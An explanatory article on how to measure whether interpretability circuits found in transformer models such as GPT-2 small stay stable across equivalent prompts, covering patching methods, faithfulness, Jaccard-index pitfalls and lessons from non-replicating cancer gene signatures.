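# Measuring whether discovered circuits are stable across equivalent inputs

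## What is a circuit, and which changes of input should leave it unchanged?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Its central object is the circuit, a small set of the network's components that a discovery method selects as responsible for one behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right name or making a verb agree with its subject. Published circuits tend to come from a single set of prompts, yet readers take them as statements about the model. If that reading is right, rewording the prompts without changing the task and applying the same method again should give roughly the same components. A circuit's stability is the degree to which this happens. Measuring stability requires knowing what can count as a component, what a discovery method does with a prompt, and which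 rewordings leave the task the same.

### The network as a graph

The models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, two kinds of unit update this list. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information already at a single token. Each unit takes the sum of earlier units' outputs as input, then adds its own output to that sum. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

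Because outputs add up, a head in the second layer feeds directly into a head in the tenth, and one can draw the computation as a graph with an edge from each unit to every later one. GPT-2 small, the model circuit researchers study most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for this model. This count includes the token embeddings (the starting values of the stream) as a source and gives every head three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine the tokens it draws on, and a value, which determines what it brings over. Of these edges, 31,320 end in a head, 1,014 in an MLP block and 157 in the final output.

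An analyst can work at any level of this graph. "Component" here means whatever the method selects from, whether heads, MLP blocks, single neurons, edges, or learned features (directions in the network's activity that a second network has extracted). This choice sets the number of candidates, which is 156 for heads and blocks and 32,491 for edges. It also affects comparisons, because two runs can find the same heads but different edges between them.

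### From a prompt to a list of scores

The field's standard test case, indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) averages 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads. Some respond to the repetition of "John", others pass on a signal that steers later heads away from "John", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

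Automated methods look for the same kind of result with less labour. They start from a pair of prompts, a clean one, which is the sentence above, and a corrupted one, which has the same form but lacks the information that settles the answer. Hanna and colleagues make the corrupted prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Sally", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". No name is repeated now, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely and the logit difference drops to near zero. The two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only one, so every difference inside the network comes from that token.

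Activation patching uses the pair to test components one at a time. The analyst runs the model on the clean prompt, runs it on the corrupted prompt while storing what every component puts out, and then runs the clean prompt again with a single component's output replaced by its stored corrupted value. If $L$ is the logit difference, $x$ the clean prompt and $e'$ the value of component $e$ on the corrupted prompt $x'$, the score is

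$$S_e(x,x') = L(x \mid e \leftarrow e') - L(x).$$

A large drop means the model was relying on that component for "Mary". One can also patch in the other direction, restoring a clean value in a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that inserting the corrupted value tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring the clean value tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can identify different components.

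Exact patching is expensive. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost at two forward passes per edge and prompt, which for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts comes to about 65 million passes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all of these with an estimate. For an edge from unit $u$ to unit $v$, with $z_u$ and $z'_u$ the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, it computes

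$$\hat S_e = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(x),$$

that is, the change in the signal times the slope of the logit difference with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once. The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation from the clean prompt, and it can be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with exact scores on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). They nevertheless judged EAP better overall than its slower rival at recovering circuits that people had previously found by hand.

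One source of error is easy to picture. If the logit difference happens to be flat around the clean prompt, the slope is zero and so is the score, even when swapping in the corrupted value would move the output a good deal. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), takes the slope at several points on the line between the two prompts and averages:

$$\hat S_e^{\,IG} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{j}{n}(x - x')\right),$$

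where $x$ and $x'$ now stand for the token embeddings of the prompts. They use five points. Blending two prompts in this way only works if they line up token by token, which is one reason why these data sets contain so many one-token names.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes ACDC, a slower alternative that starts with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each unit, ACDC tries removing each incoming edge by setting it to its corrupted value. It then checks how much further the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the extra movement is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task where GPT-2 small must name a later year, it kept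 68 of about 32,000 edges. Because ACDC tests each edge in a graph that has already lost others, the order of testing can affect which edges it keeps. For example, if two edges do the same job and either one suffices, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

### From scores to a circuit

A score belongs to one pair of prompts. To speak about a task, researchers average over a set of $N$ pairs,

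$$\bar S_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_e(x_i, x'_i),$$

and then cut. The simplest cut sorts the edges by the size of their average score and keeps the top $k$. Another keeps everything above a threshold. Hanna and colleagues prefer a greedy search that builds the circuit up edge by edge, and they afterwards delete any edge that no longer connects to the rest. They rank by absolute value so as to retain components that push against the right answer, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small too. All of these procedures turn a continuous list into a yes-or-no verdict, so two edges with nearly equal averages can end up on opposite sides of the line, and the place where one draws it affects how stable the circuit appears.

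Another of Wang and colleagues' templates gives a paraphrase of the running example: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". Its corrupted partner again replaces the second "John" with "Sally". Running the same method on this pair produces a second list of scores for the same 32,491 edges and, after the cut, a second circuit. A stability measure summarises how the two circuits compare.

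The paraphrase has pushed "Mary" from the second token to the third. Most methods do not distinguish these positions, because they give an edge one score for the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this hides mechanisms that work differently at different tokens, and they extend EAP to score positions separately. But a stability test would then count an edge at token two and the same edge at token three as different components. They address this with a schema that marks spans with the same meaning across examples, so that a test can compare the first name in one prompt with the first name in another, wherever each appears.

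Once a circuit is in hand, the usual check is faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour by itself. Hanna and colleagues feed the model clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. If $b$ is the full model's performance on clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones and $c$ the circuit's performance, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}.$$

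A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference on a somewhat different test, in which they replace everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names.

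The ratio is unreliable when the denominator is small. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice question where the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt, −0.16 on the corrupted one and 0.10 with the circuit alone. The formula returns 2.15, although the circuit's score is further from the model's clean score than the corrupted score is. Their alternative penalises deviation in either direction and gives this circuit zero. Faithfulness also depends on which edges the tester keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any unit that has at least one edge in the circuit. Keeping the extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

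### Conditions for equivalent inputs

A stability test needs inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter, and we need conditions for identifying those differences without looking at the circuit.

The task must stay the same, meaning that one rule leads from every prompt to its answer. In the running example, the rule is to name the person who occurs once. The answers must also stay the same. For a prompt and its paraphrase, this means the same token, "Mary". For two prompt sets, it means answers from the same pool, such as the hundred first names that Wang and colleagues use. Changing the output format breaks this condition even if the content stays fixed. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that grade text. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated the similarity of two descriptions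 of the same scene 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. We should expect a circuit that produces a digit to differ near the output from one that produces "No".

Equal performance by the model is the easiest condition to forget, because the prompts may look harmless. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary having a good day between the two halves of the story. A human reader still knows who received the milk, but GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. When the extra sentence was about John, the logit difference barely changed, at 3.64. By this criterion, the John insertion would count as equivalent and the Mary insertion would not, although they are the same kind of edit. Performance also affects which components are selected. If one prompt set has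 a much larger gap between clean and corrupted performance, its scores will tend to be larger overall, and a fixed threshold will then admit more components, whatever the mechanism. Uniform scaling doesn't affect a top-$k$ cut, but uneven scaling can change which components it selects.

Finally, the analyst must corrupt the original prompt and its paraphrase in the same way, because a score measures the contrast between a prompt and its corrupted version. In GPT-2, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so if "Sally" replaces the second "John", everything the network computes before that point is identical in both runs. Components active only before that point score exactly zero. Wang and colleagues replace all three names, which means those components can get nonzero scores. If the analyst corrupted the original prompt in one way and the paraphrase in the other, the circuits could differ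 even if the wording had no effect. Conmy and colleagues found that all the discovery methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

### Grades of change

Inputs that meet these conditions can still differ a little or a lot. The table orders the changes studied in the literature by how much of the prompt they alter.

| Change | Example | What might still affect the computation |
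|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | Redraw the set with replacement, or split it into random halves | Which prompts dominate the average |
| New names in one template | "When Kelly and Jack went to the store, Jack gave a drink to" | How common the names are in the training data |
| Reworded sentence or instruction | "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" | Token positions, punctuation, sentence breaks |
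| Renamed field labels | "Sentence:" becomes "Input:" in a grading prompt | Labels that heads use as landmarks |
| Changed word order | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Where the answer stands relative to the other name |

Resampling changes which prompts are in the data set and how often each appears, but not their wording. Méloux and colleagues use bootstrapping, drawing prompts from the original data set with replacement to make a hundred new ones. Each new data set repeats some prompts and leaves out roughly a third. Splitting the original data set in half instead gives two sets with no prompts in common, and the overlap between their circuits is called the split-half overlap. Because the wording stays the same in both methods, any disagreement between circuits reflects the limited number of prompts and the variation among them.

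Replacing one name with another can also change how often the word appeared in the model's training data. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this difference with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They filled the slots with tokens from four frequency bands and kept the rule fixed.

Feldhus and colleagues distinguish two levels of rewording that others treat as one. The milder level turns the question "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" into an instruction to rate the sentence's acceptability, and keeps the labels around the text. The stronger level also renames the labels, so that "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" become "Statement A:" and "Statement B:". Although the labels matter little to a human reader, they mark fixed positions in the input from which the model's later attention heads can collect information,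 so there is no reason to expect the two levels to have the same effect.

Word order comes last in the table because changing it can alter the problem itself. Wang and colleagues' templates come in two orders, which the literature calls ABBA and BABA after the sequence of names. "Mary and John … John … Mary" is ABBA, and swapping the first two names gives BABA. The rule "name the person who occurs once" works for both. A model could also use a simpler rule based on position, but that rule would have to differ between the orders. The table therefore ranks the edits themselves, and measured stability does not always follow that ranking.

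### The circularity problem

All the conditions above concern inputs and outputs. Equivalence has to be defined by behaviour so that the circuit staying the same remains a hypothesis to test. If we also required the model to process both prompts in the same way, which is what we would really like to hold fixed, a change in the circuit would only show that the prompts were not equivalent. Every circuit would then be stable by definition, and no experiment could count against a discovery method.

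A model may process two prompts differently even when people consider them equivalent and it performs equally well on both. So if the discovered circuit changes from one prompt to the other, the measurement may be unreliable, or the model may really be using a different mechanism.

Circuits found on equivalent inputs can differ because of measurement error or because the model's mechanism changes, and both happen. Wu and Barez describe an indirect-object prompt for which EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small. Randomly chosen paraphrases of that prompt yielded small circuits that did restore the model's behaviour on the original. The model therefore already had components that could produce the behaviour, but the method missed them on one wording and found them on another. This is measurement error, or at least hard to read as a change of mechanism. Other evidence points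 to a change of mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of many indirect-object prompts and grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits grouped by the order of the names (ABBA or BABA), with no clear effect of wording, while those of Pythia-160M, an open model of about the same size, grouped mainly by wording.

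The difference between those two models seems to me the most awkward part for anyone designing a test.

Swapping the two names leaves one model's circuits largely unchanged but alters the other's, so which edits are neutral depends on the model and can't be determined from the text alone. Testing this requires the same methods whose reliability is in doubt.

A partial solution is to first measure how much the circuit changes when only the sample changes. Feldhus and colleagues measure this with split-half overlap and compare it with the overlap between paraphrases. If rewording changes the circuit no more than resampling does, a second mechanism isn't needed to explain the change. If rewording changes it more, both explanations remain possible. Finding different components doesn't settle the question either, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked distinct across frequency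 bands without reliable evidence that they performed distinct computations.

### One prompt or many

Wu and Barez distinguish query circuits, which explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular input, from capability circuits, which explain how it handles a type of problem. Franco and colleagues' circuits are query circuits because each describes a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues' are capability circuits because each describes a set of prompts.

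Capability circuits are easier to find than query circuits. An edge can score highly by chance on a single prompt, but these errors average out over many prompts. With a budget of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez's query circuits recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on their prompt, while the capability circuit recovered roughly 65% on the whole data set. We should expect query circuits to vary more because of chance scores alone.

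Averaging can also hide real variation. If a prompt set is half ABBA and half BABA, and the model uses a separate route for each, the averaged scores will mix the two routes. A newly drawn set will produce the same mixture, so the capability circuit looks stable even though it may not describe what happens on any individual prompt. Stability across prompt sets can therefore be high while stability across single prompts is low.

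### What stability across inputs leaves out

Circuits also change when the analyst keeps the same inputs but changes the settings. Méloux and colleagues use "variance" for sensitivity to the sample and "robustness" for sensitivity to choices such as the scoring formula, the type of patching, or whether to combine prompts by sum or median. These choices can change the circuit drastically. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, two configurations of EAP-IG on the later-year task produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges, and their reported overlap corresponds to three shared edges. A study of stability across inputs has to fix all such settings, and its result holds only for those settings.

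A circuit could be perfectly stable across paraphrases in one trained model and still have no close counterpart in a model trained separately. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained the same architectures from different random starting points, up to fifty times each, and tested whether the same heads emerged. The third head of layer five in one model has no special relation to the third head of layer five in another, so they matched each head to the head in the other model with the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads fell from 1.0 in an early layer to about 0.70 in the middle.

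Faithfulness concerns how well one circuit performs, while stability concerns how much several circuits agree. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both recovered most of the units in earlier hand-made circuits, but EAP's circuits were often less faithful, so high overlap does not guarantee that a circuit works. Faithful circuits also need not overlap. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One run may return the first and another the second, giving two faithful circuits with no component in common. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

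## What does the Jaccard index say about two circuits?

Most circuit studies compare two lists of components with the Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union. The botanist Paul Jaccard devised it to compare the plant species of two places. For circuits $A$ and $B$ with $r$ components in common,

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} = \frac{r}{|A|+|B|-r}.$$

The index is 0 when the circuits share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Suppose a method run on GPT-2 small picks heads 5.5, 8.6, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) on the original prompts and 5.5, 7.3, 8.6, 9.9 and 10.7 on the paraphrases. Three heads appear in both circuits and seven appear in at least one, so J is 3/7, or 0.43. This is lower than the 60% that three matches out of five might suggest, because each disagreement adds two heads to the denominator, one from each circuit.

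The Jaccard index ignores components that neither circuit contains. This matters because circuits are small. Two circuits of 200 edges with none in common both leave out 32,091 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so a measure that counted shared absences as agreement would give them a score of 99%. Researchers who compare species lists have the same problem with species absent from both places. *Optimising Regionalisation Techniques*, which divides a South African region into zones by its plants, treats ignoring shared absences as possibly the most important property of a similarity measure.

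For the same reason, an analyst can compute J without knowing the universe, the full set of components that the method could have selected. With learned features, it is often unclear whether the universe should include features that never become active on the prompts, but this choice doesn't affect J. These conveniences help explain why J is also popular outside interpretability. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names it as one of the two most widely accepted measures for comparing sets of selected input variables, along with the Kuncheva index, which corrects for chance.

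### Converting J into a share of components

If both circuits have $k$ components, the formula becomes

$$J = \frac{r}{2k-r}, \qquad\text{and solving for } r \text{ gives}\qquad \frac{r}{k} = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

The second expression is the share of each circuit that the other one also contains, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

| J | Share of each circuit found in the other |
|---|---|
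| 0.90 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 89% |
| 0.56 | 72% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 25% |
| 0.04 | 8% |

Some papers report this share directly. The Dice coefficient, $2r/(|A|+|B|)$, equals $r/k$ when the sizes match. It also equals $2J/(1+J)$ for any sizes, so Dice and Jaccard always rank pairs of circuits in the same order. The overlap coefficient divides $r$ by the size of the smaller circuit. It equals Dice when the sizes match, so both are 0.6 in the five-head example. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010), a review of methods for finding disease markers, reports that Jaccard, Dice and the related Ochiai index perform similarly. The practical risk is mistaking one index for another, since a Dice score of 0.6 and a Jaccard score of 0.43 can describe the same two circuits.

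### Random circuits score above zero

Imagine picking two circuits of size $k$ blindly from a universe of $d$ components. Each component of the first has a chance of $k/d$ of turning up in the second, so the expected overlap is $k^2/d$. Putting this into the formula for J gives

$$J_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{k^2/d}{2k-k^2/d} = \frac{k}{2d-k}.$$

| Circuit | Expected overlap | J expected at random |
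|---|---|---|
| 200 of 32,491 edges | 1.2 edges | 0.003 |
| 20 of 144 heads | 2.8 heads | 0.075 |
| 72 of 144 heads | 36 heads | 0.33 |

So a J of 0.33 can reflect far more overlap than chance, or only as much as chance would produce. Two circuits of 200 edges with this score share 100 edges, while random selection would give about one. But if the circuits have 72 heads each, random selection alone would give a J of 0.33.

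The short formula is an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages. Chiêm, Crevecoeur and Delvenne (2021), in *Structure-informed functional connectivity driven by identifiable and state-specific control regions*, give the exact expression, which weights $r/(2k-r)$ by the probability of each possible overlap. Their example is a choice of 40 brain regions out of 164, for which both versions give about 0.14. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove a more general result for a slightly different kind of random choice, in which each component enters the first circuit with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, independently of everything else. The expected J is then exactly

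$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}.$$

With both probabilities equal to $k/d$, this reduces to $k/(2d-k)$. With different probabilities, it supplies a chance value for circuits of different sizes.

In *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020), Bommert and Rahnenführer say that a major drawback of one extension of the Jaccard index is that it is not corrected for chance. A corrected measure, in their sense, gives random selections the same expected score however many components are selected. The Kuncheva index and Nogueira's measure are corrected in this way, but both are calculated as if every component were equally likely to be picked, which is doubtful for circuits.

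Comparisons of J don't need the correction when $k$ and $d$ are the same throughout, because the chance value is then constant and a higher J always means more shared components. For example, an analyst who keeps the top 200 edges each time can use J to test whether paraphrasing changes the circuit more than swapping names does, but not whether heads are more stable than edges.

### Circuits of different sizes

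The overlap cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. J therefore has a ceiling:

$$J \le \frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}.$$

If one run returns 20 components and another returns the same 20 plus 80 more, J is 0.2. Two circuits of 60 components that share 20 also score 0.2. In the first case, the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, while in the second, two-thirds of each circuit's components are missing from the other. Ecologists call the first pattern nestedness and the second replacement. Baselga (2012), in *The relationship between species replacement, dissimilarity derived from nestedness, and nestedness*, recommends measures that report the two separately.

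When researchers fix the performance of circuits and let their sizes vary, the difference in size between two circuits limits how high their Jaccard index (J) can be. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched for the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on each of ten tasks, in five models. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement took up 0.71% of a model's edges, and the one for recalling an object's colour took up 3.00%. Circuits of those sizes cannot have a J above 0.24, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. The median J between tasks was 0.11, which is weaker evidence of near-total separation than it seems, because size differences kept the maximum J low for some pairs.

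They also report recall, the share of one circuit's edges that the other contains. It reaches 1 when a large circuit contains all of a small one. But recall favours large circuits, since a circuit made of the entire network would contain every other. Hanna and colleagues found that circuit size seemed to dominate their recall results. The overlap coefficient has the same weakness, so neither measure can simply replace J.

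*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows the largest effect of circuit size on J that I can find in published numbers. Mahale applied thousands of combinations of defensible settings to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. The 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit had a mean pairwise J of 0.14 and a median of 0.04, and Mahale describes the circuits as almost disjoint. However, 2,492 of the circuits had 10 edges, the smallest size, and 2,067 had 10,000, the largest. Pairs with one of each make up 18% of all pairs and can score at most 0.001. From the sizes in Mahale's table, I calculate that 47% of all pairs could not have scored above 0.04, whichever edges the method had chosen. The low median is therefore mostly due to differences in size, and is little evidence of whether two runs of equal size would find the same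 edges.

Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale compares the observed mean with the expected J for two random circuits of median size, 200 edges, and concludes that it is about 45 times higher. But two random circuits of 10,000 edges have an expected J of 0.18. Averaged over the actual mix of sizes, the expected J is roughly 0.023, so the observed mean is about six times chance. Mahale warns that pooling circuits of different sizes distorted three other statistics in the study.

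A threshold may admit no components, and J is undefined for two empty circuits because it is zero divided by zero. Mahale's threshold rule returned empty circuits for 8,279 of 15,840 combinations, which the analysis excludes. Anyone reporting a mean J should also report how many runs were empty, since the mean covers only the non-empty ones.

### Very small circuits

Two circuits of six edges each can share zero to six edges, so J can take only seven values: 0, 0.09, 0.20, 0.33, 0.50, 0.71 and 1. If two circuits of $k$ edges differ by a single swapped edge, J is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is 0.71 for six edges and 0.99 for 200.

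A fixed threshold for the Jaccard index is hard to interpret because its strictness depends on circuit size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least a hundred resampled data sets. Two six-edge circuits exceed 0.8 only if they are identical, whereas two 200-edge circuits can exceed it even if 22 edges in each are missing from the other.

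Their own results include circuits this small. For the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared circuits from several settings of the method with a six-edge reference circuit. Circuits of 3, 7 and 12 edges scored 0.286, 0.182 and 0.125, which are 2/7, 2/11 and 2/16. All three therefore share exactly two edges with the reference, and their scores differ only because their sizes do. With so few edges, printing the counts is clearer.

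### Averaging over many runs

A stability study usually has more than two runs. With $M$ runs there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, and the usual summary is the mean over all of them:

$$\bar J = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} J(C_i,C_j).$$

A hundred runs give 4,950 pairs of circuits. Very different sets of circuits can have the same mean Jaccard index over these pairs, as three invented cases show. In each case, a method returns 30 edges on each of the hundred runs.

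| What the runs return | J for individual pairs | Mean J | Edges present in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half return one circuit, half return another that shares no edge with it | 0 or 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| The same 20 edges each time, plus 10 new ones | 0.5 | 0.50 | 20 |
| A random 30 from a fixed pool of 45 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first case might mean that the model has two routes to the answer and the sample of prompts determines which one the method finds. The second has a fixed core, which a researcher could reasonably describe as the mechanism, surrounded by noise. The third has no core, only a group of edges that are roughly interchangeable by the method's criterion. Someone who read only the mean would treat all three as moderately stable. Baselga's 2012 review advises ecologists never to average pairwise indices when the question concerns a pattern across many sites.

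Reporting the spread of J helps identify the first case, because values concentrated near 0 and 1 suggest clusters. It helps much less in distinguishing the second case from the third. That requires each edge's selection frequency (the share of runs in which it appears), which is 100% for the core edges in the second case and about 67% for every edge in the third.

Two tasks can have similar mean J but very different spreads. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, mean J was 0.42 on the later-year task and 0.39 on the indirect-object task, but their reported variances give standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.33. On the later-year task, most pairs of circuits overlapped to a similar, moderate degree, while on the indirect-object task some pairs were nearly identical and others had almost nothing in common. Clusters of similar circuits would produce this wider spread,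 but so would very small circuits, where changing one or two edges changes J a lot. For GPT-2 small, they sometimes saw several separate peaks in the distribution of J. They considered this consistent with several distinct circuits that all meet the selection criteria, though they could not rule out that a few borderline edges were included in some runs and excluded in others.

The number of pairs can also make a mean look more precise than it is. Each run takes part in 99 of the 4,950 comparisons, so one odd sample of prompts lowers 99 values at once. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent will usually be far too small. Mahale avoids this by resampling whole runs rather than individual pairs and recomputing the mean each time.

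## What did cancer researchers learn from gene lists that did not replicate?

Cancer researchers had the same problem in the early 2000s, with genes instead of network components. They had begun to predict which breast tumours would spread by using microarrays, chips that measure how active each of many thousands of genes is in a piece of tissue. Each prediction was based on a gene signature, a short list of usually a few dozen genes. Such predictions were needed because local treatment alone cures about 60–70% of patients whose cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, but the guidelines of the time recommended additional drug treatment for 85–90% of them.

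### Two lists with three genes in common

Laura van 't Veer and colleagues published a 70-gene signature for breast cancer in 2002. According to *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005), van 't Veer's team measured about 25,000 genes in tumours from 78 patients, ranked the genes by how strongly their activity correlated with the spread of the cancer within five years, and kept the top 70. They then tested a classifier built on those genes on 19 other patients. Circuit discovery makes the same kind of top-$k$ cut, but ranks components by their patching scores across pairs of prompts rather than genes by their correlations across patients.

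Three years later, a team in Rotterdam published a 76-gene signature for much the same purpose. The team set aside 171 of its 286 patients for testing. It divided the other 115 by whether their tumours had oestrogen receptors, then chose 60 genes for one group and 16 for the other. Among the test patients, the signature flagged 52 of the 56 tumours that later spread, along with 60 of the 115 that did not. Randomly chosen sets of 76 genes barely separated the tumours that spread from those that did not.

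The Amsterdam and Rotterdam lists share three genes, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.02. The overlap is small partly because the teams used different chips and the Amsterdam patients were younger. Only 38 of the Rotterdam genes were on the Amsterdam chip, so the lists could not have shared more than 38. Two random lists of these lengths from 20,000 genes would share a quarter of a gene on average. The actual overlap is about ten times that, so the two studies had found related signals in the data, even though their lists were almost entirely different.

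### One data set, many lists

To test whether differences in chips and patient groups explained the disagreement, Ein-Dor and colleagues applied the Amsterdam method to the Amsterdam data alone, varying only which patients went into the training set. After filtering, they had 96 patients and 5,852 genes. When they repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients, two top-70 lists shared 33.7 genes on average. This overlap is inflated because any two such draws have at least 58 patients in common. When they drew with replacement to imitate separate groups of patients, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes, a Jaccard index of roughly 0.10.

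They trace this to three features of the data. Some 1,234 genes correlated with survival, far more than the 70 places on the list. None stood out, since even the leading genes had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. And with 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation typically moved by about 0.1 from one sample to the next, enough to lift a gene from far down the ranking into the top 70. Any ranking with many close, noisy scores will be similarly unstable when it is cut at a fixed length.

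Ein-Dor and colleagues then kept the same training patients and built classifiers from genes lower in the ranking, one from genes 71 to 140, another from genes 141 to 210, and so on. Seven of these lower groups, the last at ranks 701 to 770, predicted outcomes as well as the top 70 did. In over 70% of 1,000 random splits of the patients, at least one lower group matched the top 70. Each split had only 19 test patients, so a modest advantage for the top genes could have gone unnoticed.

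Other data sets gave unstable lists too. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalysed the seven largest studies that had used microarrays to predict cancer outcomes, using many random training sets for each study instead of the original one. The gene lists depended heavily on which patients were in the training set, and in five of the seven studies the predictions were no better than chance. A later review by the same researchers, *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (2007), reports how often each gene was selected in the Amsterdam data. Across 500 random draws of 78 patients, each producing a 50-gene list, 564 different genes appeared at least once. Only 14 of the 70 genes published by van 't Veer and colleagues appeared in more than half of the lists, as did 10 genes they had not published.

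Resampling patients reveals only some of the arbitrariness in a gene list. Ioannidis (2005) points out in *Microarrays and molecular research*, a comment on the 2005 reanalysis, that an analyst can also vary the cut-offs, the follow-up time and the patients to exclude, and with enough freedom can make almost any gene look significant. He calls for validation by completely independent teams. Ein-Dor and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different choices for each arbitrary decision, as Mahale later did for circuits.

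### How many patients would be enough?

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, turned the diagnosis into a calculation. Suppose gene $j$ has a true correlation $z_j$ with outcome, and a study of $n$ patients measures

$$\hat z_j = z_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim N(0,\sigma_n^2),$$

where the noise $\sigma_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Two imaginary studies share the true values but receive fresh noise, and each keeps its top genes. The model then gives the probability of any particular overlap. For two breast-cancer lists to share half their genes, it calls for several thousand patients. The number is so large because noise of this kind falls only with the square root of the sample size. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.02 takes 25 times as many patients, or about 1,900 where there had been 77.

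Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight data sets from real tumours into one of 1,372 samples. Even with 600 samples per signature, independently developed signatures shared only 16.6% of their genes on average. But with 300 samples per signature, their predictions already agreed on 94.6% of outcomes.

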